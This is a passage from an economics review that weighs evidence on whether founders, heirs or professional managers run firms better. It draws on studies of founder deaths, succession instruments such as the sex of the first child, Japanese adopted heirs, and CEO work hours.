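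Adams and colleagues expected that the simple comparison might be misleading, and correcting it made the founders' premium larger. This seems to be because founders often leave when things have gone well. Both very good and very bad results made a departure more likely, but good results mattered more. A founder who wants her daughter to succeed her will find it easier to persuade the board after three record years. Adams and colleagues also cite Noam Wasserman's study of 202 internet companies, in which founders were more likely to give up the top job after reaching a milestone such as finishing the product.

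The correction depends on valid instruments, and the number of founders is a questionable one. Three engineers who start a company together may build a different sort of business from one who starts alone, and the difference could last long after they leave. The share of founders who have died is a more convincing instrument. But it still compares founders with everyone who might replace them, so some of the measured premium may come from weak heirs at the companies whose founders have died.

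Villalonga and Amit also attempted a correction, using a statistical model that first predicts which companies will have a founder or an heir in charge. It made both effects much larger. The premium for founders without extra voting power rose to 3.91, which is more than the average q of their companies, 3.42. This result is better ignored because it implies that without their founders these companies would have had a q of about −0.5, and a company's market value can't be negative.

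The findings of Parise and of Adams and colleagues could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Founders may be concentrated at fast-growing companies, which inflates the premium, and may also tend to leave such companies at a high point, which reduces it. These data don't show which effect is larger.

### When founders die

A founder's death removes her at a time that neither she nor the board chose. Companies whose founders die young should otherwise be much like companies whose founders live, so a difference in later performance between the two groups is good evidence of what the founder contributed.

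Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied what happened to startups in Norway after the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, they found these entrepreneurs in tax records covering 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and counted anyone who had owned at least 10% of a firm at the start as an entrepreneur. Small startups became less likely to survive when an entrepreneur died. Larger ones mostly survived but grew less than they would have, and their sales were on average about 60% lower than if the entrepreneur had lived.

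An earlier draft, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), explains the method in more detail. It covers only founders who had owned more than half of their firm, 205 of whom died. The economists matched each dead founder's firm with a similar one that had started in the same year and whose founder lived, and compared how the two changed. Four or five years after the death, the firms that had lost their founders were no closer to catching up, although the economists had expected a dip followed by a recovery. Sales fell much more than employment, which suggests that the remaining staff got less done without the founder.

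Heirs may have closed some firms that were worth running only for the founder's enjoyment, but this can't be the whole explanation, because bankruptcies doubled, and in Norway a bankruptcy normally means that creditors have taken over. Sales also fell sharply among firms that stayed open.

Losing any boss suddenly is disruptive, so Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of CEOs who had founded their firm with the deaths of CEOs who had not. The founders' deaths did much more damage. The effect was also larger in industries with highly educated entrepreneurs and heavy research spending, which is what we would expect if much of the loss was knowledge the founder had never passed on.

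Hvide's earlier work, which included a pilot study, produced a very different result. *Dead Founders*, a short blog post by Lien (2008), summarised a paper of his from that time in which a founder's death had an "almost unnoticeable" effect on all the usual measures. Lien concluded that founders matter for spotting an opportunity and starting a firm, but that other people can manage it just as well afterwards. The later versions deserve more weight because they use many more years of accounts. However, the exact figure calls for some caution, since the estimate changed from roughly nothing to 60% as the data improved.

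The results on firm size also differ between drafts. In 2015, the economists found no effect in the largest fifth of firms, those with more than about eight employees, but in the 2022 version they found a substantial loss among larger startups. The 2015 group would have included only about 40 deaths, too few to rule out such a loss. Even the larger startups are small, young companies, and in the 2015 draft the damage was greatest when the firm was no more than seven years old at the founder's death. A founder who retires at 65 has often run her company for 30 years, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to what will happen when she leaves.

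Older private firms can also depend heavily on one person. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick (2019), in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, used American tax records to study private businesses whose profits are taxed as the owners' personal income. Profit fell by about three-quarters when an owner died prematurely or retired. Some of these owners will have inherited or bought the business, so the result applies to working owners in general, not only founders. If it holds for heirs too, an heir who has run a firm for 20 years can become as hard to replace as a founder.

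The fall in profit overstates the damage to the business itself, though. An owner who works full-time may take most of her pay as profit. Suppose a dental practice makes $400,000 a year, and the owner does work that another dentist would charge $250,000 to do. If she dies and the practice hires that dentist, profit falls by more than 60%, even if every patient stays. Some owners also retire because they expect business to get worse, a problem that studying deaths instead of retirements avoids.

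### Why share prices rose

Deaths at listed companies seem to give the opposite result. In 1985, Bruce Johnson and colleagues published a study of how share prices responded to the sudden deaths of senior executives at 53 American companies. Adams and colleagues report that these prices reacted little on average but rose when the executive was a founder. According to Becker and Hvide's 2015 draft, Pérez-González confirmed the finding for founder-CEOs with later data.

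This is hard to reconcile with a founder premium as large as the one in the Fortune 500. If founders accounted for the whole gap between a q of 3.12 and one of about 1.96, the sudden death of a typical founder-CEO should reduce the company's market value by more than a third. Any rise suggests that investors attribute most of that value to the business and expect it to remain after the founder dies.

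A company's share price can rise when its founder dies even if the founder was good for the business. Johnson and colleagues suggested that founders have more bargaining power than hired managers and keep more of the profits, so other shareholders gain when a cheaper CEO takes over. The economist William Schwert offered another explanation, also described by Adams and colleagues: a founder often owns enough shares to block a takeover, and her death may break up that holding. Suppose a company is worth $100 million with its founder and would be worth $95 million without her. If her death creates a one-in-four chance that someone will buy it for $140 million, it is now worth about $106 million. The share price rises by about 6%, even though the founder had been adding $5 million to the company's value. In support of this explanation, Myron Slovin and Marie Sushka found that prices rose more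 when the dead executive had owned a large stake, whether or not he was a founder or CEO.

Listed companies are also older and larger than Norwegian startups, and have had more time to hire capable managers and write down how things are done. The two sets of results are consistent if a founder's personal contribution is large when the firm is young and declines as others learn to do the founder's job. However, a share price reflects investors' expectations on the day of the news, while Becker and Hvide observed firms over several years. Few of the 53 executives can have been founders, so the Norwegian evidence is much stronger.

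### Deaths and the performance of heirs

A founder's sudden death allows no handover, so it is a useful test of how much the firm's success depends on knowledge and relationships that only she had. But it probably exaggerates what a firm loses in an ordinary succession, because a founder who plans to retire can spend years introducing her successor to customers and explaining past decisions. Death may also cause losses unrelated to knowledge, for example if a bank had lent money on the founder's personal guarantee or if her relatives fall out over who owns what.

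Studies of founder deaths tell us even less about whether heirs are worse than professionals. They measure the effect of losing the founder, whoever replaces her. A firm could lose 60% of its sales under an able daughter, an incompetent son or an experienced outsider if none of them had the founder's contacts. Researchers need to compare heirs with professionals to separate the effect of the successor's quality from the effect of losing the founder.

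Becker and Hvide offer one hint in the heirs' favour. In their 2015 draft, firms in which a relative of the founder had been a co-owner from the start seemed to withstand the founder's death better than the others. A relative who already knows the suppliers and has a stake in the firm may preserve some of what would otherwise be lost. But such firms made up less than 6% of the sample, which would mean only about a dozen deaths, and they do not say how many of those relatives went on to run the firm.

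## Heirs against professional managers: studies of successions

Pérez-González made the best-known simple comparison of heirs with professional CEOs, using listed American companies. He was also one of the four economists who wrote the Danish study, which tried to establish cause.

### Heirs at American listed companies

Pérez-González began with the non-financial companies listed in the United States in 1994. He kept those that dated from before 1971 and had a founder still involved, an individual who owned at least 5% of the shares, or several relatives among the directors, executives or shareholders. He then searched news reports for changes of CEO and found the 335 successions.

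In the year before the succession, firms that went on to appoint heirs had an average operating return on assets of 14.1%, against 13.9% for those that appointed professionals, and their market-to-book ratios were almost identical. From the three years before the succession to the three years after, returns fell by 1.9 percentage points at the heirs' firms and rose by 0.2 at the professionals' firms. That gap is about 15% of the original return. It was 14% when each firm was compared with others in its industry that had been performing equally well. The gap in market-to-book ratios was 16%.

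As in Denmark, the adjustment changes the apparent source of the gap. Adjusted returns fell by only 0.6 points under heirs and rose by 1.5 under professionals, so most of the gap comes from the improvement under professionals.

Pérez-González found no sign that professional managers cut jobs or sold off property faster than heirs did. This makes it less likely that they raised profits by breaking promises the family had made to its workers.

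In his sample, profitability fell by 2.2 points more when the heir belonged to the third generation or a later one than when the heir belonged to the second. The difference was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the estimate is rough because only about 40 of the American heirs were from the third generation or later. Villalonga and Amit found the opposite pattern in the market value of Fortune 500 companies. Both findings could be right, since a firm that survives to the third generation may be worth as much as a non-family firm and still become less profitable when a grandchild takes over.

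### The college split

Pérez-González also looked up where each CEO had been an undergraduate. He classed 189 colleges as selective, using the 1980 guide *Barron's Profiles of American Colleges*. The standard was low because a college could qualify by mainly considering applicants from the top half of their high-school class. The table gives the average change in operating return, in percentage points, adjusted for industry and earlier performance.

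| CEO's undergraduate college | Number of heirs | Change under heirs | Number of professionals | Change under professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most competitive (33 colleges) | 22 | +0.2 | 29 | +1.7 |
| Highly competitive (52 colleges) | 15 | +1.3 | 15 | −0.1 |
| Very competitive (104 colleges) | 31 | +1.4 | 29 | +0.9 |
| Other American colleges | 46 | −2.9 | 102 | +2.2 |
| Foreign or unknown | 8 | −1.1 | 38 | +0.4 |

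The 68 heirs from the selective colleges did about as well as professionals, and the other 54 account for the whole gap. Before any adjustment, returns at the firms run by those 54 fell by 4.3 points, more than a quarter of the earlier level, with declines at 40 of the firms. These firms' returns and market-to-book ratios ended up around 25% lower than those of firms that appointed professionals.

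The results match Pérez-González's prediction that an heir's college would matter and a professional's would not, which is good evidence that some families did not screen their heirs properly. The table does not show that CEOs in general need a good education. Professionals from the less selective American colleges did better than any other large group, and heirs did worse overall than professionals even though they were more likely to have attended a selective college (56% against 34%).

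The split is weaker evidence about why those heirs did badly, since it doesn't separate low ability from low effort. The families may also have differed in other ways. Heirs from less selective colleges tended to take over smaller and more profitable firms that did less research, and a family that appoints an unpromising son may be lax about other things too. Matching firms on earlier performance only partly corrects for these differences. His decision to count CEOs with foreign or unknown colleges as "less selective" is unlikely to explain the result, because it affected only eight heirs, and the 46 from known American colleges did worse than those eight.

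The damage may have come partly from slower sales growth and higher costs. After the succession, sales at these firms grew about seven percentage points a year more slowly than at other heirs' firms. Direct production costs also rose by about 3% of sales, although that estimate is less certain.

### How the Danish estimate works

The American study cannot account for prospects that only the family could see, so Bennedsen and colleagues relied on the sex of the departing CEO's first child. Their sample had 4,692 successions after they excluded CEOs without children.

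| | First child a boy | First child a girl |
|---|---|---|
| Successions | 2,476 | 2,216 |
| The CEO's own child took over | 23.5% | 12.7% |
| Another relative took over | 15.5% | 16.7% |
| Any relative took over | 39.0% | 29.4% |

The sex of the first child strongly affected whether a son or daughter took over but had almost no effect on whether a spouse, sibling or other relative did.

Out of every 1,000 firms where the first child was a boy, relatives take over 390, which is 96 more than where the first child was a girl. In the simplest version of the analysis, profitability fell by 1.2 percentage points more in the boy-first firms, which adds up to 1,200 points across 1,000 firms. If the child's sex affects a firm only by changing who becomes CEO, the 96 extra heirs account for the whole difference, so they lowered profitability at their firms by an average of about 12.5 points. The study's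 exact estimate is 12.6.

Adjusting for each firm's size, age and earlier profitability reduced the difference between the two groups of firms to between 0.8 and 0.9 points, and the estimate to about nine points. The figure of eight given earlier comes from rounding 0.83 down to 0.8. Because the method divides one small number by another, the result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21 points for the simplest version and from about 1 to 16 for the most fully adjusted one. The headline claim of "at least four percentage points" is therefore near the bottom of the first range.

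A typical firm in the sample earned 6.7% on its assets. If a professional would have kept the return at that level, a nine-point drop under an heir would mean a loss of more than 2%. A firm with assets of $1.4 million would lose about $32,000 a year instead of making about $94,000. An effect this large is a reason to check the assumptions behind it carefully.

### Other ways a first-born son could affect the firm

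The arithmetic fails if a first-born son changes the firm in some way besides becoming its CEO. For example, parents who want a son might keep having children until they get one, and a larger family might run its business differently. Bennedsen and colleagues found no sign of this. CEOs had an average of 2.2 children whether the first was a boy or a girl, and 6.7% of each group were divorced. More than 80% of the first children were born before 1980, when few parents could learn the sex before birth. The two groups' profitability also did not diverge in the years before the succession.

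The strongest challenge comes from a Finnish study, *Planning for Family Succession* (Domnisoru and Miller, 2025), which linked company records to the population register and followed entrepreneurs' families from the birth of the first child. People who had been self-employed for most of their careers had about 2.5% more children if the first was a girl. In family firms in male-dominated industries, more than 40% of CEOs' sons had worked at their father's firm before the succession, and daughters were 24 percentage points less likely to have done so. A boy could therefore affect the business for a decade before anyone had to choose a new CEO. Domnisoru and Miller also cite Japanese research in which family firms with a potential successor grew and invested more.

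Even a tiny effect of this kind would matter, because dividing by 0.096 makes it about ten times larger. Owners with an eldest son might, for example, put off an unpopular reorganisation so that he can take charge of it later. If this lowered profitability after the succession by 0.3 points on average, the estimated cost of an heir would be about three points too high. An equal effect in the opposite direction would make the estimate about three points too low.

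Domnisoru and Miller's own data are fairly reassuring on this point, however. Among firms with a board, they found no significant difference in size four years before the succession between those with a first-born son and those with a first-born daughter. The very small businesses without a board had slightly fewer employees if the first child was a girl. A son who joins a two-person business increases its workforce by 50%, but the Danish study covers limited companies, most of which are bigger than that. The Finnish findings are a good reason to distrust the exact size of the Danish estimate, but not to conclude that heirs are harmless.

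### Why the estimate is so much larger than the simple gap

In a simple comparison of the same Danish firms, heirs trail professionals by only 1.4 points, or 0.8 points after adjusting for the firm's characteristics. Bennedsen and colleagues think this comparison understates the gap. If relatives tend to take over when business is about to improve, or outsiders tend to get the harder jobs, a weak heir can look almost as good as an able professional.

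Another possibility is that the heirs behind the larger estimate are worse than most, because that estimate leaves out families that would have chosen a relative whatever the first child's sex. Letting the first child's sex decide is very different from the Japanese custom, which Domnisoru and Miller mention, of adopting a promising adult as heir.

A rough calculation suggests that a group of unusually weak heirs could explain the whole discrepancy. If having a boy first changed the decision in 9.6% of families, about 236 heirs in the sample took over because the first child was a boy. That is roughly one in seven of the 1,617 relatives who succeeded a CEO with children. If each of these 236 lowered their firm's performance by 12.6 points, they would lower the average for all heirs by 1.8 points. For the simple gap of 1.4 points to be correct for heirs as a whole, the others would have to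 perform about half a point better than professionals.

The estimates suggest that heirs appointed because of the child's sex were less qualified than the average heir, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average heir was 17 percentage points less likely than a professional to have attended college, and the estimated gap for heirs appointed because of the child's sex was 31 points. The gaps in previous CEO experience were 13 and 24 points, respectively. These estimates are so imprecise that the two groups could be equally qualified, or one could be much less qualified than the other.

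The loss was also nearly 16 points in industries with highly educated workers, but only about five points, and not statistically significant, in industries where family successions were common. One would expect the smaller loss there if families keep control mainly where an heir can do the job, which is another reason to think the typical heir does less harm than the main estimate implies.

The nine-point figure is best understood as the loss when a child's sex decides who runs the company. It is much weaker evidence about heirs whom the family would have chosen in any case. For those heirs, the Danish data are compatible with either a large loss hidden by good timing or hardly any loss.

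### What CEO deaths add

The sex of the first child is random, but the date on which a CEO steps down isn't, because an owner with a son might wait until the boy is ready or retire early to make room for him. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore tried a different instrumental variable, whether the departing CEO had died in the year of the succession. They estimated a loss of 3.7 points when an heir took over, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 6.5.

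This estimate is much more precise than the others, and it comes from a different group of families, those in which a death changed who took over. But it is valid only if the death affects profits solely by changing the successor. That is hard to believe, because Becker and Hvide found that startups lost much of their sales when an entrepreneur died. The estimate probably makes heirs look worse than they are. In Domnisoru and Miller's Finnish family firms, a death preceded about 10% of sons' successions and 14% of daughters', but only 3% of professionals'. If deaths in Danish firms also tend to bring in relatives, the estimated effect of appointing a relative will include the damage done by the death itself.

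The researchers also combined the two methods by looking only at successions that followed a death and comparing them by the sex of the first child. In principle this is the cleanest test, since nobody chooses the timing or the child's sex. But with only 447 successions, the estimated loss of 15 points had a margin of error of almost 28 points either way, which is too imprecise to be evidence for or against heirs.

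An owner's choice of retirement date doesn't seem to explain the main result. Among CEOs who left between the ages of 55 and 70, the estimated loss was 8.4 points, about the same as in the whole sample. The heirs' firms also showed no recovery in later years, so the heirs' adjustment to the job probably doesn't fully explain the loss.

### Children and other relatives in Finland

Domnisoru and Miller repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with almost 19,000 Finnish successions between 2002 and 2016. They also separated the CEO's own children from other relatives, including spouses, siblings, parents and children-in-law.

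At firms that passed to relatives other than a son or daughter, average revenue fell by about 18% and employment by about 11% compared with firms that appointed professionals. The typical firm's relative fall in revenue was smaller, at around 5%. Firms that passed to a son or daughter showed no significant difference in average revenue from those that appointed professionals, and their assets grew by about 3% more. Profitability at the typical firm run by a son or daughter was 0.9 percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared when Domnisoru and Miller compared each firm with its industry.

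These are simple comparisons between successions that happened in very different circumstances. When a son or daughter took over, the departing CEOs were 62 or 63 on average, and about 40% were retiring. When another relative took over, the departing CEOs were only 45 on average, younger than the relatives who replaced them, and just 10% were retiring. A 45-year-old who hands his company to his wife may be ill, or he may have moved on to a more promising venture. Either could cause the firm to shrink afterwards, however capable she is.

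The Finnish results may help explain the simple Danish gap of 1.4 points, because just over half of the Danish heirs were relatives other than the CEO's children. They can't explain the larger causal estimate, which applies to succession by the CEO's children. The sex of the first child affected how often those children took over but had almost no effect on how often other relatives did.

Domnisoru and Miller also used the first-child method, but learned almost nothing about profitability from it. Their estimate of a child's effect on operating return had a standard error of 215 percentage points, compared with about four in Denmark, so it is compatible with both the Danish result and its opposite. They report that a Swedish study by L. Bach similarly found no loss under heirs in the simple comparison and produced an imprecise causal estimate.

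The Nordic studies contradict each other less sharply than their headlines suggest. The simple comparisons give different results for children, but they also measure different things. The best Finnish results for heirs are about the size of the firm, while the Danish ones are about profit. An heir who keeps staff a professional would have let go could do well on size and badly on profit. Only the Danish study has a causal estimate precise enough to be useful. Preparation may matter as well. *Underperformance in Family Successions* (Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson, 2025) reports that in Norway, heirs who have worked outside the family firm perform much like professionals.

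### When families take back control

Some families appoint a professional and later return the job to a relative. In *Nepotism or Stewardship?*, Barroso, Kowalewski and Luitel (2026) examined these reversals at listed family firms around the world, as well as changes from a family CEO to a hired one. Their July 2026 article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, describes more than 1,600 CEO appointments. In 55% of them one hired CEO replaced another, in 36% a hired CEO replaced a family member, and in 9%, or about 150 cases, a family member replaced a hired CEO. Almost no family CEOs were directly succeeded by a relative.

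Profitability improved in the three years after a relative returned to the top job, but valuation multiples, which compare a firm's market value with a figure from its accounts, fell. Barroso and his co-authors suggest that investors worry about incompetent heirs even when the business is doing well. But multiples also tended to fall after a family CEO gave way to a professional, so fear of heirs can't be the whole explanation. If the multiple is based on earnings, some of the fall could reflect higher profits rather than pessimism among investors. A company worth $150 million that earns $10 million has a multiple of 15. If earnings rise to $12 million and the market value doesn't change, the multiple drops to 12.5.

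The evidence on how investors react to succession announcements is inconsistent. The abstract of *Nepotism or Stewardship?* reports that share prices reacted positively to the appointment of professionals and negatively to the return of relatives, but the ECGI article reports about the same small rise after both. It adds that investors favoured professionals more when the family held a large share of the votes, perhaps because the family could have kept the job but chose to give it up. In Pérez-González's American sample, share prices rose by 1.7% when a firm named a professional and barely moved when it named an heir. Much of that difference came from 40 CEOs hired from outside the company, whose appointments raised prices by 4.8%. When he compared heirs only with professionals promoted from within, the gap was no longer significant. In the newer study, nearly 60% of the professionals who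 replaced family CEOs were also promoted from within, which may partly explain the weak average reaction.

Profitability rose under returning relatives, but these heirs are very different from those in the American and Danish studies, so the results do not necessarily conflict. In Pérez-González's American sample, 98 of the 122 family CEOs took over directly from a relative. A family that already employs a hired CEO can easily appoint another, so it may bring back a relative only when it has a strong candidate. The Danish estimate, by contrast, comes from families that chose a relative but would have hired an outsider if their eldest child had been a girl.

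The American and Danish studies compare firms run by heirs with firms run by professionals, whereas an improvement after a relative returns is a change within the same firm. A family is most likely to take back management after a hired manager has had a few bad years, and profits would often recover from such a low point under a new professional as well.

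## Evidence on selection, motivation and lost knowledge inside firms

Economists have looked for the causes of weak performance partly by comparing heirs chosen on merit with those chosen by birth, and heirs who came to the family firm from a career elsewhere with those who had never worked anywhere else. If one group does as well as professional managers and the other doesn't, the difference between the groups may help explain the weak performance.

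### Sons chosen for their ability

Japanese business families can avoid the small-pool effect by bringing in an heir from outside. A family with no son, or no suitable one, can marry a daughter to an able manager, adopt a grown man as a son, or do both with the same man. The adopted son takes the family's name and can become its head. Of the 80,790 adoptions registered in Japan in 2000, 98% were of adults. In 1958 Osamu Matsuda, a 28-year-old who had worked in a bank, married the eldest daughter of the head of Suzuki Motors and was adopted by him. Osamu became the company's president in 1978, and later chose a son-in-law over his own son as successor.

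In *Adoptive expectations*, Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues (2013) tested whether adopted heirs run companies better than blood heirs do. They followed 1,367 non-financial companies that had been listed in Japan between 1949 and 1970, using accounts from 1962 to 2000 and family trees to identify who ran each company each year.

| Who was in charge | Return on assets | Tobin's q | Annual sales growth |
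|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 7.1% | 1.45 | 14.7% |
| Adopted son or son-in-law | 5.8% | 1.46 | 9.6% |
| Blood heir | 4.6% | 1.43 | 7.6% |
| Professional, with the family still a large shareholder | 3.8% | 1.40 | 5.6% |
| No founding family involved | 4.2% | 1.37 | 7.3% |

Founders' firms were much younger and smaller than the rest, so the raw averages are hard to compare. After adjusting for age, size, debt, industry and year, the economists found that firms run by adopted sons and sons-in-law earned a return 0.56 percentage points higher than firms run by blood heirs. Their firms did not differ significantly from founders' firms on return or Tobin's q, though sales at founders' firms grew about two percentage points a year faster.

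Mehrotra and colleagues also studied 425 transfers of control, comparing each firm's results in the two years before with the two years after. Returns rose 2.2 percentage points more under an adopted son or son-in-law than under a blood heir, and 3.0 points more than under a professional appointed while the family remained a large shareholder. These are big differences for firms whose returns averaged 4.6%, but only 42 of the 425 successors were adopted sons or sons-in-law.

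Comparing adopted sons and sons-in-law with blood heirs is the better test of selection. Both groups headed the family firm for about 18 years on average, so they had similar power and security. The adopted sons and sons-in-law were twice as likely to have a degree from an elite university that admits students strictly on merit. But most of them had not grown up expecting to inherit the company, so they may have been more motivated as well as more able.

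The comparison with professionals suggests that ability only partly explains the difference in performance. A family can recruit a son-in-law and a hired manager from much the same pool, yet profits rose most under sons-in-law and least under hired managers. The hired managers stayed only about six years on average and had no prospect of a family fortune. Either families searched harder for a son-in-law than for an employee, or sons-in-law did better work because of their position in the family.

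### Objections to the Japanese results

Blind and Lottanti von Mandach (2015), in *Not a Coincidence*, dispute both the method and the interpretation of the study by Mehrotra and colleagues, who left out 117 successions that came within seven years of an earlier one without giving a reason or checking how this affected the results. CEOs' results tend to get worse after a few years in the job, so a long-serving CEO's successor has more room to improve them. The critics suspect that sons-in-law more often followed long-serving CEOs, and that the missing cases include many sons-in-law who took over from a brother or other relative who had held the job only briefly. The original study controls for whether the departing CEO was over 65 but not for how long he had served.

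This is a reasonable worry, but Blind and Lottanti von Mandach did not have the data and could not test it.

Blind and Lottanti von Mandach also suggest that good firms attract sons-in-law. An ambitious manager would rather marry into a thriving company than a struggling one, and the son of a very rich family may prefer living on dividends to running the business. In support, they note that the firms of adopted sons and sons-in-law had 45% more assets than those of blood heirs, and that the families' shareholdings were about a fifth larger.

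This could explain why such firms were more profitable on average, but it less easily explains why their profits would rise after the succession. For that, the firm would have to be doing well when the family arranged the marriage and doing worse by the time the son-in-law took over. That is possible, since the two events were 20 years apart at Suzuki.

The critics also doubt that adoption has much to do with it. They found that none of seven heirs named by Mehrotra and colleagues had been adopted before marrying into the family, and four had never been adopted. They argue that families in modern Japan use adult adoption mostly to save inheritance tax. If a family can replace a disappointing son only when it has an unmarried daughter for the new heir to marry, the son has less to fear. But choosing a son-in-law for his talent widens the pool of candidates whether or not he is adopted, so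 this objection barely weakens the selection explanation.

The advantage of adopted sons and sons-in-law seems to have faded with time. Blind and Lottanti von Mandach cite work by Zenichi Shishido and colleagues in which firms run by these heirs earned better returns than non-family firms only between 1962 and 1985. In a study by Takuji Saito, sons-in-law did worse than blood sons in the 1990s. Arranged marriages became much rarer over the same decades, and there is little reason to expect a husband chosen for love to be a good manager. The decline therefore roughly fits the selection explanation, although corporate governance and family shareholdings were also changing.

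### Inheritance and the will to work

Mehrotra and colleagues think the threat of replacement also made blood sons work harder. Firms run by blood heirs earned somewhat higher returns if the family had previously put an adopted son or son-in-law in charge, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

In the 1890s, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie argued that large inheritances deaden talent and energy. Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen tested this idea in *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993), using tax records to see whether people worked before and after they inherited. Single people who inherited about $150,000 were roughly four times more likely to leave the labour force than those who inherited less than $25,000. There was weaker evidence that people who kept working worked less.

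These results support Carnegie's view of heirs in general, but they are much weaker evidence about heirs who run companies. Heirs who stop working won't be CEOs, so if the least motivated drop out, those who remain may be keener than average. On the other hand, the heir to a company may have known since childhood that he would inherit, and comparing the years just before and after the inheritance would miss any effect of that expectation on how hard he worked at 20.

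An inheritance can also lead people to work more. It can give them the money to start a business, and the self-employed tend to work longer hours than employees, according to IZA World of Labor's *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply*.

To measure effort, Bandiera, Lemos and colleagues compiled diaries of how 1,114 CEOs spent their working time. In *Managing the family firm* (2018), they found that family CEOs worked 9% fewer hours than professional CEOs. An early version of the study focused on India but found similar differences in other countries, including the United States. The average CEO in that version's sample worked nine hours a day, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research article *CEO Behavior*, and 9% of that is just under 50 minutes.

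Firms did better when their CEOs worked longer, and the difference in hours between family and professional CEOs accounts for 18% of the gap in their firms' performance. If family CEOs trailed by 10 points overall, they would trail professionals who work the same hours by about 8.2 points. Longer hours would not necessarily close 18% of the gap, because good performance can also cause long hours, as when a CEO stays late to handle a surge in orders. Hours are also a crude measure of effort, since a CEO can be at work without working hard.

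### Monsoon rain and cricket

Family CEOs might work less only because their firms need less of their time. To test this, the researchers used events unrelated to the firm that make work less appealing. In India, these were days of extreme monsoon rain, when getting to the office is harder, and days when popular cricket matches were on television, when leaving early is more tempting.

Two CEOs in the same city face the same storm and can watch the same match. If the family CEO cuts his hours more than the professional CEO does, he probably values leisure more or has more freedom to take it. A difference in the firms' ordinary workload would not explain why the gap in hours widens on the day of a match. Bandiera and colleagues drew the same conclusion about family CEOs from this kind of evidence.

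Only the first of those possibilities is the Carnegie conjecture, that a rich heir takes more time off because extra income matters less to him. The second concerns job security, which could affect people who inherited no wealth. A hired manager might also take time off to watch cricket if the board couldn't dismiss him, and a politician might do less for a constituency that will re-elect him for his surname. The tests are therefore good evidence that many family CEOs have weaker incentives to work, but not that inherited wealth is the reason.

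### Heirs who learned the business at home

*Underperformance in Family Successions* reports that, among heirs in Norway, those who had spent years learning from the leader they replaced did worse than other heirs. If much of a leader's value lies in tacit knowledge, they should have done better.

Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson studied 2,372 family firms that changed CEO between 2005 and 2010, and compared them with firms whose succession came at least six years later. The family had to own at least a third of the shares and keep control after the succession. An heir counted as an insider if he or she was already a full-time employee or director of the firm three years before the succession year. The new CEOs were 1,170 inside heirs, 419 outside heirs and 783 professionals. The table gives the change in operating return on assets after the succession, in percentage points, relative to the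 comparison firms.

| Successor | All heirs | Sons only | First-born sons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside heir | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Outside heir | +2.06 | +2.18 | +2.84 |
| Professional | +1.30 | +1.30 | +1.30 |

Overall, heirs trailed professionals by 1.1 points. Outside heirs did at least as well as professionals, so inside heirs account for the whole gap. Inside heirs trailed outside heirs by 2.5 points, and the difference was about as large among sons.

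The typical inside son had spent around ten years in the firm, and at least 45% of inside heirs had never worked full-time anywhere else. Fewer than a fifth of outside sons had ever worked full-time in the firm they took over.

Some of the gap could come from firms drifting back towards the average. Four years before the succession, the inside heirs' firms were earning 12.2% and the outside heirs' firms 10.2%, so the later changes brought the two groups roughly level. But the economists found no significant gap when they repeated the analysis with false succession dates three or four years too early, which makes it less likely that the groups were already converging.

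### The trouble for the lost-knowledge explanation

The inside heirs did worst, even though they had the most time to learn what the old leader knew. They did particularly badly when the departing CEO died, which is when existing contacts and experience should be most valuable. Few of the departing CEOs died, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a long apprenticeship protects the firm.

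The comparison firms had not yet changed leaders, so measuring against them can reveal a loss shared by heirs and professionals, which comparing only those two groups would miss. If a leader's departure destroyed much valuable knowledge, returns should have fallen relative to the comparison firms, whoever took over. Instead, returns rose under outside heirs and professionals and did not change significantly under inside heirs.

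New leaders may have brought improvements that outweighed the knowledge they lacked. The sample also leaves out families that sold their firms around the time of the succession, which happened in about 30% of CEO changes.

Founders' deaths severely damaged Norwegian startups, so personal knowledge clearly matters in some firms. But the family firms in this study were at least five years old, half were older than about 16, and more than half of the CEOs who handed over to a son stayed on the board. Much of what the old leader knew had probably already spread to others or was still available to the successor.

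### Experience or ability?

Kustec and colleagues suggest that an heir who learns the business from his parents also learns their beliefs about how to run it. Outside heirs, who had generally come from much larger firms, behaved as if they had different beliefs. More managers and staff left after they took over, and their firms borrowed more and grew faster than inside heirs' firms, which shrank relative to the comparison firms.

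The gap was no longer statistically significant once the economists controlled for the number of outside employers an heir had worked for or the years he had spent away. This is weaker support than it sounds, because both measures are nearly the same as the distinction between inside and outside heirs.

The rival explanation is that abler children get better job offers and leave. Because the comparison is only between sons, neither group draws on a wider pool of relatives, but the brother who left may still be abler. Families may also call back only the children who have done well elsewhere, while a child already working at the firm may get the job by default. Differences in education and earlier experience as a CEO did not explain the gap, but employers may notice talent that official records don't capture.

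If this is right, the Norwegian results are mainly evidence about selection. Which reading is correct may not matter much to a family choosing a successor, because a successful career elsewhere is a good sign in an heir even if the heir learned nothing from it.

### Promises to employees

Heirs may also run firms differently because of the family's obligations to its staff. In *The Ties That Bind*, Scur and Lemos (2019) studied structured management practices, the formal routines for monitoring production, setting targets, and selecting and rewarding staff. They combined family histories from 912 manufacturing firms in Latin America and Europe with scores from the World Management Survey, an international research project that interviews plant managers and scores 18 of these practices from 1 to 5.

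In a simple comparison, heirs' firms scored 0.23 standard deviations lower on management than firms with dispersed shareholders. To better isolate the effect of family succession, the economists used whether the departing CEO had at least one son as an instrumental variable, controlling for the number of children. Having a son made a family succession about 30 percentage points more likely and lowered the later management score by 0.27 standard deviations. Dividing 0.27 by 0.30 gives a drop of about 0.9 standard deviations for each family succession that happened because there was a son, close to their own estimate of 0.96, or about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Based on other research on the benefits of these management practices, they put the implied productivity loss at about 10%.

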